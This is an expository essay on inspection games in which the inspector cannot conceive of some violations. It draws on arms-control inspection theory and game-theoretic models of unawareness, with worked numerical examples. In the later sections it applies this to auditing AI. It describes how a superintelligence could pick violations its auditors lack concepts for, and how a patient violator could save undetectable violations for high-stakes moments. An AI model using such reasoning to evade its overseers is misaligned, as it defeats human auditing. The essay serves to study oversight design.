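# Inspection under unawareness: auditing when the inspector cannot conceive of some violations

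## Inspection games, and why not knowing differs from not conceiving

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps rules that it has agreed to but may want to break. The rules can come from an arms control treaty, a tax code or the conditions of carriage on a bus. The inspector can rarely check everything, and the inspectee knows this and plans around it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, gives a way to work out how much checking is enough and where to check.

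In inspection under unawareness, the inspectee can break the rules in ways the inspector has never thought of. The inspector assigns these violations no probability, not even zero, because they are missing from its picture of the situation. Theorists have studied inspection games since the early 1960s and unawareness since the late 1980s, but little work combines the two. There appears to be no published inspection game in which the inspector cannot conceive of some violation, so working out how an inspection regime performs in that case requires combining results from both fields.

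### From test bans to a general theory

The early work came out of the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events within a fixed time. These might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit, or seismic events that could be hidden explosions under a nuclear test ban. Dresher worked out the best way to spread the inspections, given the number of inspections allowed and the number of events to cover.

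Dresher treated the inspector's loss as the inspectee's gain. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, rightly dropped that assumption, since a treaty violation is bad for the inspector even when the inspector catches it. Maschler also noticed that an inspector can announce its inspection policy in advance, while an inspectee that has promised to comply can hardly announce that it will cheat.

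*Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the later history by treaty. Theorists worked on a test ban until about 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led them to study nuclear material accounting and its measurement errors. From about 1985 they faced more far-reaching agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. By the time of the standard survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field also covered auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

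*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from two similar problems. Factory quality control has no adversary, because the defects are accidental. A destroyer hunting a submarine has an adversary, but the submarine breaks no rule by hiding. An inspector's main aim is to prevent violations, and detecting them is secondary.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose the inspectee can comply, which is worth 0 to it, or commit a violation K. If the inspector misses K, the inspectee gains 10. If the inspector catches K, the inspectee loses 40. Let x be the probability that the inspector catches K when it happens. The inspectee then has no reason to commit K as long as

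10(1 − x) − 40x ≤ 0, that is, x ≥ 10/50 = 0.2.

This value is the deterrence threshold, the lowest probability of detection at which a violator no longer expects to gain. For a gain g and a penalty b, it is g/(g + b). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition as an upper limit on the probability of missing a violation, which is 0.8 here.

An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and a missed violation lowers it by 20. For simplicity, we assume that an inspection always finds K if K is there, and that a caught violation doesn't lower the inspector's payoff any further than the inspection itself does. The table gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second.

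| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee commits K |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −40 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector saves money by staying away. If the inspector is sure to stay away, the inspectee commits K, but then the inspector wants to inspect, and the inspectee wants to comply again. In the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own), both players choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The inspector must inspect 20% of the time, which makes the inspectee's expected payoff from K equal to 0. The inspectee must violate at a rate q that makes the expected benefit of an inspection equal its cost, so 20q = 1 and q is 5%. The inspector loses an average of 1 per round.

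The inspector can do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 20% of the time, and decides when to inspect with a random device whose odds the inspectee can verify. The inspectee then gets 0 whether it complies or cheats. It complies, because otherwise the inspector could announce a rate slightly above 20% and make cheating a losing choice. The inspector inspects as often as before, but its only loss is 0.2 per round from inspecting, because it misses no violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves this for a broad class of two-by-two games, and then for longer games in which the inspector has a limited number of visits that the inspectee can count. In those longer games, the inspectee complies while visits remain and cheats once they run out.

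The inspector's commitment must be binding, because an inspector that expects full compliance would rather skip a visit and save the cost. If the inspectee suspects this, the two are back in the first version of the game. Treaty bodies and regulators can often bind themselves by statute or published procedure, so the committed inspector is a reasonable model of them.

Whether the inspector can commit also affects what a heavier penalty achieves. Raising the penalty for K from 40 to 90 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, so a committed inspector can deter K with half the inspections. Without commitment, the inspector also inspects half as often, but the inspectee still violates 5% of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's own costs of 1 and 20. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. It reappears in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which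 sets up an inspection game between an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks it. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than they should have in equilibrium. The 5% therefore describes the incentives better than it predicts how people behave.

Real inspections miss some violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and spots a deficiency in a checked control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching any one deficient control is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in a single audit, and about 0.69 over three annual audits. If leaving a control deficient had the payoffs of K, the 0.32 chance from a single audit would exceed the threshold of 0.2, and checking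 five controls a year would be enough to meet it.

### Why the calculation needs a complete list

All of this arithmetic runs over a list of violations, and so far the list has had one kind of entry. An inspectee with several options will take the most profitable, so deterrence needs every one of them to be unprofitable. Call the set of violations really open to the inspectee V. The condition becomes

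x_v ≥ g_v/(g_v + b_v) for every violation v in V,

where x_v is the probability of catching v, g_v the gain from it and b_v the penalty.

As long as the inspector knows the whole list of violations, a longer list creates only a problem of resources. Suppose a violator gains 40 from a second violation if undetected and loses 40 if caught, so its threshold is 0.5. If each visit can look for only one kind of violation, the inspector needs to spend 20% of its possible visits on K and 50% on the second violation, which is feasible. A third violation with a threshold of 0.5 brings the total to 120%. The inspector cannot deter all three, but it knows this and can ask for more staff or heavier penalties.

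Suppose V contains a violation missing from the inspector's modelled action space, the set of moves that the inspector believes the inspectee has. The inspector directs no visits at it, so x_v is 0 unless a check meant for something else happens to expose it. When x_v is 0, the condition fails for any gain above zero. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the inspectee expects g_v(1 − 0) − b_v × 0 = g_v. In the data-protection audit, this corresponds to a twenty-first control that nobody wrote down, whose chance of selection is 0, while each of the others has a chance of 8/20. More skilled auditors or more annual audits do not help, because the chance is zero every year. Every threshold that the inspector knows of is still met, so its calculation contains no error that would reveal the gap.

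The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory rules out surprise by giving the players knowledge of all the possibilities (quoted in Schipper 2021, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*). Inspection theorists have tried to list many violations. Dresher's memorandum, for example, already allowed for an inspectee that tampers with the population the inspector samples. But this only adds tampering to the list, which may still lack other violations.

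Munich's public transport gives a small everyday case. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of their own cost in fines. In the two-by-two model that Avenhaus built for the problem, fines and inspection costs should balance in equilibrium, and the fares and penalties of the time roughly fitted the model's other prediction, about how often to check. Avenhaus puts part of the discrepancy down to habitual fare dodgers who recognise the inspectors and get away before the check. The model's passenger can buy a ticket or not buy one. Spotting the inspector is a third move, and the table has no column for it. (Avenhaus had of course thought of that move, which is why it could go into the explanation. An unaware inspector would have had only the puzzling accounts.)

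### Unsure, certain, unaware

Three hypothetical inspectors visit the same factory, which has been making forbidden goods on a hidden second production line. None of them has found the line, but they differ in what they could do next.

One inspector knows that factories can have hidden lines and is unsure whether this one does. This is uncertainty. The inspector may put a figure on it, say 5%, or may feel unable to settle on any figure; economists call the latter ambiguity. Either way the possibility is on the list, and the inspector can weigh a search for it against other uses of the day. Inspection theory copes well with this kind of ignorance. In von Stengel's longer game the inspector never finds out whether a violation took place in the periods that it skipped, yet its best policy is exactly the one that it would follow if somebody told it after every period. (The result does require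 the penalty to be proportional to the gain from the violation.)

Another inspector has considered a hidden line and ruled it out, perhaps because the building looks too small, and so gives the violation probability zero. This inspector may not look for the line, just as if the idea had never come up. But because the inspector has the concept, they can follow a colleague's argument that the measurements are wrong, or check anyway as a precaution.

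Assigning a violation probability zero is not always a mistake. The committed inspector in the worked example is right to give K probability zero, because inspecting 20% of the time has removed the reason to commit it. The inspector still inspects for K without expecting to find it. Avenhaus argues similarly that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without asking what a state would get by deviating, in answer to officials who object that analysts always imagine a state cheating on a treaty it has ratified. To ask that question, the inspector must include the deviation in its model but need not think it likely.

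The last inspector has no concept of a hidden line, so it has never considered whether a factory could have one and has no opinion to revise. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this condition as a lack of conception, and uncertainty as a lack of information. If asked to list everything it considers impossible, this inspector would not include the hidden line.

The difference between certainty and unawareness can even show in behaviour, at least in principle. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses the notion of a null event, one whose attached payoffs make no difference to what a person chooses. Suppose the inspector's employment contract includes a bonus payable if the factory has no hidden line. An inspector who gives the hidden line probability zero counts the bonus as certain income and will accept a lower salary because of it. The same inspector would ignore a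 bonus payable if there is a hidden line. So for this inspector the event is null and its opposite is anything but. For an inspector who lacks the concept, both are null. It reads past the clause either way, much as an investor in Schipper's discussion may buy a firm while perceiving only some of its opportunities and liabilities. Logicians express the same idea as a symmetry condition: a person is aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its negation. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) points to this condition as a help in telling unawareness from an assignment of zero probability. (The example has a practical catch, since a clause that spelled out what a hidden line was would give the inspector the concept.)

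An inspector can suspect in a general way that its list is incomplete, but it cannot name an item it is unaware of, because naming the item would put it on the list.

These cases involve two kinds of change of mind, which Schipper's 2021 paper distinguishes: learning, in which a player discards possibilities, and discovery, in which it adds possibilities it had not conceived before. Standard inspection games include a great deal of learning but no discovery. An inspector that visits the loading dock in March and finds no contraband learns something about March. If an inspector instead realises that a factory can contain a second line, it has made a discovery and must redo its whole allocation of visits to meet a new threshold.

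### When the inspectee knows more

There is reason to expect inspectors to lack the relevant concepts more often than the people they inspect. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, observe that people often hire an agent because the agent has more experience than they do. A government buying a new kind of weapon may be unable to conceive of everything that drives the contractor's costs. Their paper is about procurement, but an inspector is in much the same position with the operator of a chemical plant or a trading desk.

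What follows assumes that someone can impose the agreed penalty on an inspectee that is caught, and that inspectors report what they find and take no bribes. Both assumptions can fail in practice, and economists study the incentives of enforcers and collusion in a separate literature. We make the assumptions here to isolate one difficulty, which is that even an honest inspector backed by an enormous penalty cannot deter a violation that it has no chance of catching.

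That difficulty is likely to be greatest when the inspectee is a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Researchers have begun to apply inspection games to AI. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), for example, an auditor commits to a policy and a developer responds to it. But that auditor faces a human organisation and knows what kinds of response to expect. A superintelligence might break its terms in ways that no human auditor has a concept for, and an auditor might not recognise such a violation even when looking at the evidence. It might also know which concepts its auditors lack and choose its violations accordingly. The question is whether any inspection policy that people could write down and carry out would make detection likely enough to deter violations that nobody on the inspecting side can describe.

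## Modelling an inspector who lacks the concept of a violation

A model of the unaware inspector needs two descriptions of the same situation, an accurate one that includes every violation open to the inspectee and the inspector's own, which omits some of them. Economists' standard models of knowledge contain only one description, which everybody shares. A theorem from 1998 shows why a small repair, such as labelling the events that the inspector never thinks about, would not be enough.

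### Why a single set of states fails

The standard model of knowledge starts from a set of states. A state is a complete description of one way the world could be, and an event is the set of states in which some statement is true. For example, if a factory may or may not have a hidden production line, and may or may not have exceeded its declared output, there are four states, and the event "the factory has a hidden line" consists of two of them. In each state, the inspector considers some states possible and knows an event if it holds in all of those states.

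Let Know(E) be the set of states in which the inspector knows event E, and Unaware(E) the set of states in which it is unaware of E. These sets are also events, so the inspector can know or fail to know them. For instance, Know(Unaware(E)) is the event that the inspector knows it is unaware of E.

In its usual form, the model assumes that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it, which rules out unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations could forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know. Other theorists had therefore tried dropping this assumption and keeping the rest of the model.

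Dekel and colleagues proved that this does not go far enough. They asked for three properties that unawareness ought to have:

- Plausibility: if the inspector is unaware of E, it does not know E, and it does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: the inspector never knows that it is unaware of E.
- AU introspection: if the inspector is unaware of E, it is also unaware of being unaware of E.

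The standard model also implies necessitation, which means that the inspector knows anything that is true in every state, such as that a hidden line either exists or doesn't.

Together these make unawareness impossible, although each looks harmless on its own. Let E be the event that the factory has a hidden line, and let F be the event Unaware(E). Suppose that the inspector is unaware of E in some state s.

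1. By AU introspection, the inspector in s is also unaware of F.
2. By plausibility, applied to F, the inspector in s does not know that it does not know F.
3. By KU introspection, the inspector does not know F in any state at all. So "the inspector does not know F" is true everywhere, and as an event it is simply the full set of states.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together mean that the inspector in s does not know the full set of states. Necessitation requires it to know exactly that, in every state. So there is no such state s.

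Giving up necessitation, the obvious assumption to drop, doesn't help on its own, because the standard model also assumes that someone who knows an event knows whatever follows from it. The full set of states follows from every event, since some state always obtains. An inspector who doesn't know the full set therefore can't know any event, so the model now implies that anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. But a real inspector who has never thought of hidden lines still knows how much steel arrived in March.

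Dekel and colleagues found an artificial example that drops both assumptions and satisfies all three properties, but the person in it fails to know an obvious truth about something he is aware of. If we require people to recognise such truths ("if there is a hidden line, there is a hidden line"), a person is again aware of either everything or nothing.

A puzzle about Sherlock Holmes, from the same paper, helps locate the fault. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a canine one. The night was quiet, so Holmes concludes that there was no intruder. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three cases possible. On the quiet night he doesn't know that there was a human intruder, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every level. This looks like unawareness. But he is in this condition only on the quiet night, so the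 model represents "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "the night was quiet" by the same set of states. Since Watson is aware of the possibility of a quiet night, the model also makes him aware of his own unawareness, which breaks AU introspection.

The states in such a model are both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the descriptions in Watson's head. For someone who lacks a concept, the two should differ. A statement about hidden lines should be neither true nor false in the states the unaware inspector has in mind. Dekel and colleagues sketched a model with separate "subjective" states of this sort, without claiming that it was the right one.

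Some papers dispute how widely the theorem applies. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates three notions of awareness and argues that an ordinary set of states may be inadequate for only one of them. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) proposes a different definition of knowledge, meant to let the standard model represent some unawareness. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* lets the possibilities themselves be incomplete, so that it can represent a player who knows that an opponent can move up or down but has no concept of a third move, and who is also unaware of this gap. These disputes concern which properties awareness has in general. All three properties of Dekel and colleagues seem right for the inspector who has never conceived of a hidden line, so the inspector needs its own, less detailed description of the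 possibilities.

### Trees ordered by richness

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, represented the poorer pictures by using several sets of states instead of one. The factory example would have a rich set of four states and a poor set of two, which distinguish only whether the factory has exceeded its declared output. Removing everything about hidden lines from a rich state gives the corresponding poor state. The true state may be a rich one, but the unaware inspector considers only poor states possible.

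This blocks the proof at its third step. "The inspector does not know F" used to be true in every state. Now it is true only in the states rich enough to describe a hidden line, because F mentions one. In the poor states it is neither true nor false. The inspector fails to know this event because it cannot express the event, and it still knows every obvious truth it can express.

With several sets of states, a model can also represent what people believe about one another's unawareness. In an example in Schipper's 2014 survey, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has conceived of the other's possibility, and each correctly believes that the other is unaware of the one they have in mind. So the owner thinks the buyer has conceived of nothing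 that would change the price, although the buyer has conceived of the innovation. An inspectee can reason about an inspector in the same way, but it avoids this mistake if it has conceived of everything the inspector has.

To describe an inspection, the model also needs moves and payoffs. Game theorists draw these as a tree that branches wherever a player has a choice, with payoffs at the ends. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) replaces the single tree with a family of trees. The richest tree shows everything that can physically happen, and cutting branches from it produces the poorer ones. One tree is richer than another if it contains all of the other's positions.

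In an ordinary game, a player's information set is the group of positions in the game tree that the player cannot tell apart when moving. Heifetz and colleagues allow this set to lie in a poorer tree than the one containing the player's actual position. For example, the inspector might be in a tree where the inspectee can comply, commit K or commit some further violation, while its information set is in a tree where the inspectee can only comply or commit K. The inspector chooses a move by reasoning in the poorer tree, but the move's consequences follow in the richer one.

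In these games, every move that a player has in mind must really be available, and players must remember what they did and knew. Another rule, which has no counterpart in ordinary games, is that a player with an incomplete picture of the game expects to keep that picture. An inspector can plan for learning next week that output was too high, but not for discovering hidden lines, because the plan would have to mention something the inspector cannot yet conceive of. A "strategy" is therefore the modeller's record of what a player would do in each situation, including situations the player could not describe.

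Deleting the unconceived move from a single tree is not an adequate substitute for the family of trees. Heifetz and colleagues show why with a story about two people, here called Ann and Bob, who want to meet at a concert. If both go to Bach, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if one goes to each, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert, which Bob likes best whatever Ann does and which would give Ann 2 if she joined him.

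Suppose first that the Mozart concert is out of town and Bob can reach it only in Ann's car, which she doesn't lend him. Bob reasons that she could have had 2 by lending it, so she must be aiming for 3, and he meets her at Bach. Now suppose that the Mozart concert is in town but Bob has never heard of it, and Ann doesn't tell him. He doesn't realise that she has passed anything up, so he infers nothing from her silence, and either of the other two concerts makes sense to him. Bob can't go to the Mozart concert in either case, but he can draw a conclusion from what Ann didn't do only if he is aware of the concert. Inspectors routinely rely on such conclusions. For example, an inspector who has heard of hidden lines may suspect one on seeing a second power cable into the building.

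Later work keeps the family of trees. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), for example, uses one tree for each level of awareness. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) stresses that players may be unaware of some of their own moves, and lets them choose only the moves they are aware of. An inspector without the concept of a hidden line is also unaware of one of its own moves, so it cannot order a search for such a line even if it has the staff and equipment.

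### Augmented games and generalized Nash equilibrium

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, built a similar framework and extended Nash equilibrium to it. In their running example, player A moves first and can go down, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player, or across, which gives player B the move. If B then goes down, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If B goes across, A gets 0 and B gets 2.

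B prefers down to across, so when both players see the whole game, A can safely go across and collect 2. If A is unaware that B can go down, A expects going across to lead to 0 and takes the 1 instead. "A across, B down" is still a Nash equilibrium of the full game, but it is useless as a prediction because A would have to anticipate a move that A cannot conceive of.

Halpern and Rêgo define an augmented game as a game tree that also records, at each position, which courses of play the player to move is aware of. A full model is a collection of augmented games, one of which describes what is really going on. A function maps each position in each game to the game that the player moving there believes is the real one, and to the positions in that game that the player considers possible.

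Their main calculation concerns doubt about somebody else's awareness. Both players now see every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of being able to go down. The model needs three games. One is the real game. In A's version, a chance move at the start decides whether B is aware. The last is the game as an unaware B would see it, where B can only go across. If an aware B would go down, going across gives A an expected payoff of

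2(1 − p) + 0 × p = 2(1 − p),

which is more than the sure payoff of 1 as long as p is below 1/2. Above 1/2, A goes down and both players end up with 1, even though both of them know about the move that would have given them 2 and 3.

This answer comes from a generalized Nash equilibrium, which assigns a separate strategy to each combination of a player and a game that the player might take to be real. Each strategy must be a best response, within that game, to the strategies of the others who appear in it. The B who knows about going down and the B who doesn't are therefore treated as different agents. Halpern and Rêgo defend this by noting that players cannot prepare for a change in their view of the game that they don't foresee, and cannot revise their earlier moves once it comes. They use the same device to prove that every game with awareness has a generalized Nash equilibrium. They join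 all the games in the collection into one large ordinary game, treat each combination of a player and a game the player might take to be real as a separate player, and show that this large game has a Nash equilibrium.

The definition allows some equilibria in which a player plans a bad move. In the example, there is another equilibrium for any value of p, in which the aware B plans to go across and A therefore goes down. B's plan is bad, but it doesn't lower B's payoff because B never gets to move. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, exclude such plans by adapting sequential equilibrium, which requires a sensible choice at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

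The two frameworks differ mainly in how they represent awareness. Heifetz and colleagues use the information set, which contains only positions that the player can conceive of. Halpern and Rêgo's information sets group positions in which the player has received the same signals. These may include positions that the player could never imagine, so the separate function has to represent awareness. Schipper finds these information sets hard to interpret because they describe a sort of knowledge that the player cannot use.

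His more serious objection is to using equilibrium at all. The usual justification for Nash equilibrium is that people have played for long enough to learn what the others do. But players can't have learned how to respond to a move they have never conceived of, and if that move turns up during play, their old expectations are of little use. Heifetz and colleagues therefore use rationalizability, a weaker requirement that rules out only strategies that no reasonable belief about the other players could support. Ideally, an inspection model should give the same answer under equilibrium and rationalizability, and the example below largely does.

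### Why probability zero is not a substitute

For a single decision, unawareness is nearly equivalent to assigning probability zero. Schipper shows in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* that a modeller can reproduce an unaware person's choices exactly by putting probability zero on every state the person doesn't reason about. But these probabilities can't be the person's own beliefs, because no one could sincerely say, "I assign this probability zero because I am unaware of it."

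People's responses to news reveal the difference. Heifetz and colleagues consider a decision maker who must choose policy 0 or 1. The right choice depends on whether the true state is 0 or 1, which only an expert can see. Both lose 1 if the policy doesn't match the state, and the expert loses a further 10 for a false report. The expert can send only "0" or "1", so the expert cannot explain what a report refers to. Suppose the expert sends "1".

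A decision maker who knew about state 1 but gave it probability zero will now switch to policy 1, which is correct. An expert in state 0 would have lost 10 and gained nothing by sending "1", so the sensible explanation is that state 1 has occurred. A decision maker who has never conceived of state 1 cannot consider that explanation. To this person, the expert has acted irrationally and policy 0 still looks best, so the message has no effect even though the expert is honest and wants the same outcome.

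The surprise may also lead the decision maker to imagine the wrong new state. In another version of the example, the decision maker imagines a state in which the expert gains by promoting a policy that would hurt the decision maker. The message is fully consistent with that state, so the decision maker again stays with policy 0.

The same thing could happen at the factory if an employee left the inspector a note reading "count the shifts again". An inspector who had ruled out a hidden line may see that the extra workers must be going somewhere, while one who lacks the concept of a hidden line may attribute the note to confusion or a grudge over pay.

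### An inspection game with an unconceived violation

These tools are enough to extend the worked example, again with illustrative numbers. Violation K keeps its payoffs, a gain of 10 undetected and a loss of 40 detected. The inspectee now has a second violation, U, which gains it 8 undetected and costs it 40 detected. The inspector has no concept of U. The formula g/(g + b) puts the deterrence threshold for U at

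8/(8 + 40) = 1/6.

So U is a little less tempting than K and takes less effort to deter. But the inspector can only order checks for K, and U comes to light only if one of these checks happens to expose it. Let d be the probability that a check for K exposes U when U is there. This is incidental detection. If the inspector checks at rate q, it catches U with probability q·d, and deterrence requires

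q·d ≥ 1/6.

The table shows how often the inspector would have to check for K in order to deter U.

| Incidental detection, d | Inspection rate needed to deter U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.83 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.17 | 100% |
| below 0.17 | no rate is enough |

The 20% inspection rate that deters K also deters U only if d, the share of inspections that would expose U, is at least 0.83. Even with an inspection in every period, d has to be at least about 0.17. If d = 0, the inspectee gains 8 from U no matter how often the inspector visits.

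The inspector cannot look up d or estimate it directly, because it concerns a violation the inspector hasn't thought of. Its value depends both on what a check uncovers and on whether the inspector recognises it as a problem. Suppose half of all checks for K turn up some trace of U, but the inspector recognises the trace as a problem only one time in three and otherwise explains it away, like the decision maker who ignored the expert. Then d is 1/6, and only constant inspection would be enough.

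The problem is worse because the inspectee can choose which violation to commit. Suppose there are two unconceived violations with the same payoffs as U, one with d = 0.9 and the other with d = 0.3. At an inspection rate of 20%, the inspector would catch them 18% and 6% of the time. The first rate is enough to deter, but the second leaves an expected gain of 8 − 48 × 0.06, or about 5.1, so a well-informed inspectee will choose the second violation. The average d of 0.6 is therefore no guide to how safe the regime is.

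Heavier penalties help less than one might expect, even when d is well above zero. Suppose that the penalty for every violation rises from 40 to 400. The threshold for K drops to 10/410, about 2.4%, and an inspector that is trying to save money will cut its inspections to match. The threshold for U drops too, to 8/408, about 2.0%. So d must now be at least 0.80, compared with 0.83 before. However high the penalty goes, the requirement never falls below 0.8, which is the gain from U divided by the gain from K. An inspector that went on checking 20% of the time would need a d of only about 0.1, but its own calculation gives it no reason to spend the money. (If U paid more than K, checking at K's threshold would fail to deter U even with d = 1.)

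Now take the version of the game in which the inspector cannot commit to a rate in advance, and set d to 0. Assume that a missed U costs the inspector 20, just as a missed K does. The real game has these payoffs, with the inspector's first:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee commits K | Inspectee commits U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks for K | −1, 0 | −1, −40 | −21, 8 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, 10 | −20, 8 |

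The inspector's own game is the same table without the last column. A generalized Nash equilibrium therefore specifies a strategy for the inspector, one for the inspectee the inspector imagines, and one for the real inspectee. The inspector and the imagined inspectee play the equilibrium of the original example, in which the inspector checks 20% of the time and the inspectee commits K 5% of the time. At that rate of checking, the real inspectee gets 0 from complying or from K but 8 from U, so it commits U in every period.

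| Average per period | If U did not exist | With U, inspector unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies | 95% | 0% |
| Undetected violation | 4% | 100% |
| Detected violation | 1% | 0% |
| Inspectee's gain | 0 | 8 |
| Inspector's loss | 1 | 20.2 |

The inspector behaves the same way in both columns, following the best policy for the game it believes it is playing. The detected violations disappear because the inspectee no longer has a reason to use K.

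Schipper's doubts about equilibrium matter little here. U yields 8 whether or not the inspector turns up, so complying is a mistake whatever the inspectee expects the inspector to do. An inspectee that thinks inspection is very unlikely might prefer K, which yields 10 if missed, but U is better once the chance of inspection exceeds 4%. Rationalizability, a weaker requirement than equilibrium, is therefore enough to show that the inspectee will not comply, but not which violation it will choose.

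Commitment, which was so valuable in the original example, doesn't help the inspector here either. An inspector that binds itself to a 20% inspection rate expects full compliance, but the inspectee commits U in every period, as it would at any other rate above 4%.

In this example, becoming aware of U saves the inspector almost nothing unless it leads to a check that can find U. If the inspector has the concept but no such check, and plays the ordinary game with all three columns, it expects U and reduces its checks for K to 4% because K has become a minor concern. The inspectee commits U 95% of the time and K 5% of the time, and the inspector loses 20 per period, compared with 20.2 when it was unaware. An aware inspector could not keep assigning U a probability of zero in this equilibrium, which is another difference between it and the unaware inspector. If a separate visit could find U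 as reliably as the existing visits find K, and at the same cost, a committed inspector could spend 20% of its possible visits on K and 17% on U. It would deter both violations and lose about 0.37 per period.

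## Whether repeated inspection uncovers the missing violation

In the example with U, the inspector was assumed to keep the same picture of the game in every period, however long the violations went on. A real inspector may return to the same site for years, and one accidental find could be enough to add U to its list of possible violations. The chance of such a find depends largely on the inspectee, because an inspector can only stumble on something that the inspectee does.

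### How discovery starts and stops

Schipper models the accumulation of such finds as a discovery process. The players play a game in which some of them are unaware of some moves. Afterwards, each player adds any new moves they saw to their view of the game, and next time they play the enlarged version. This continues until no player sees anything new in a round. The game is then self-confirming, meaning that play based on the players' views never contradicts those views.

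In one example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and delegating is better for her in both cases, so she delegates. The agent has a third option, which he prefers to the other two. He takes it and gets 10, while she gets 0. She has now seen the option, so she does the job herself in every later round. Earlier solution concepts for games with unawareness all predict the first round correctly. Schipper objects to calling that outcome an equilibrium because it can happen only once.

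In this example, unawareness is a problem for only one period, but in a richer version some of it is permanent. The principal now has a move that the agent doesn't know about. If he chose one of his ordinary actions, she could respond with this move, and both would get their best result. Because he can't imagine that response, the ordinary action looks worse to him than his third option, so he never chooses it and never sees the response. After one round the principal knows about his third option, but he still doesn't know about her move, and nothing they do later will change this. She would like to tell him, but the game gives her no way to do so. Schipper suspects that most real situations leave some people unaware of something in this way.

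A mistake can change what the players learn. If the agent had irrationally chosen the ordinary action in the first round, he would have discovered the principal's response. Both would then have settled on the best result, and the principal would never have learned about the agent's third option.

Discovery always stops eventually, because players in the model don't forget moves and a finite game contains only so many moves to discover. By Schipper's existence theorem, every finite game with unawareness has a discovery process in which the players use only rationalizable strategies and which ends in a self-confirming game. That game has an equilibrium, also in rationalizable strategies, in which nobody discovers anything and nobody's beliefs turn out wrong. However, players may still be unaware of some moves when discovery stops, and an inspector may have made ten discoveries by then or none.

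The model assumes that players know their own payoffs when a round ends, which matters a good deal for inspection. In the example with U, a visit during a violation gives the inspector a payoff of −21, which is not in its own table. An inspector that could observe its payoff would therefore know after one such visit that something was wrong. Real inspectors can seldom do this. The harm from a secret weapons programme or falsified accounts may take years to appear, and until then the inspector has only its own reports. From here on, we therefore assume that the inspector sees only whether a visit caught anything.

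### What a patient inspectee would do

Schipper also assumes players are impatient, so each cares only about the current round. The agent takes his 10 without considering that the principal will never delegate to him again. This assumption keeps the players from manipulating one another across rounds, and Schipper leaves more far-sighted players to future research.

A two-round game in the same paper hints at what they might do. In the first round, one player reveals a move that the other hadn't known about. In the second round, the first player doesn't make that move, and the other, who now knows it was available, draws the conclusion that the first player wanted. Someone who can gain by revealing a move at the right time can presumably also gain by hiding one.

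In the example with U, suppose that a committed inspector visits in 20% of periods and that half of its visits would expose U (d = 0.5). Each use of U then carries a 10% risk of detection. Suppose also that once the inspector has caught U, it checks for U from then on, and the inspectee can gain nothing more from using it.

If the gain from U is always 8, the inspectee's patience makes no difference. The inspectee expects 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 3.2 from each use of U, and waiting only postpones that gain.

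Suppose that in one period out of 20, at random, U would gain 200 instead of 8, and the inspectee can see when such a period arrives. An impatient inspectee still uses U in every period, and the inspector discovers it after 10 periods on average. A patient inspectee, which values a gain in the next period at 99% of the same gain now, does better to use U only in the high-gain periods. Its expected total is then about 589, compared with about 109 if it used U in every period. The inspector now takes 200 periods on average to discover U. In both cases an average of nine violations go undetected first, but the patient inspectee gains 200 from each of them.

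An inspectee's impatience helps the inspector. A far-sighted inspectee knows that each violation the inspector hasn't conceived of could alert the inspector to that kind of violation, so it saves them for when the stakes are highest.

### A record that is too clean

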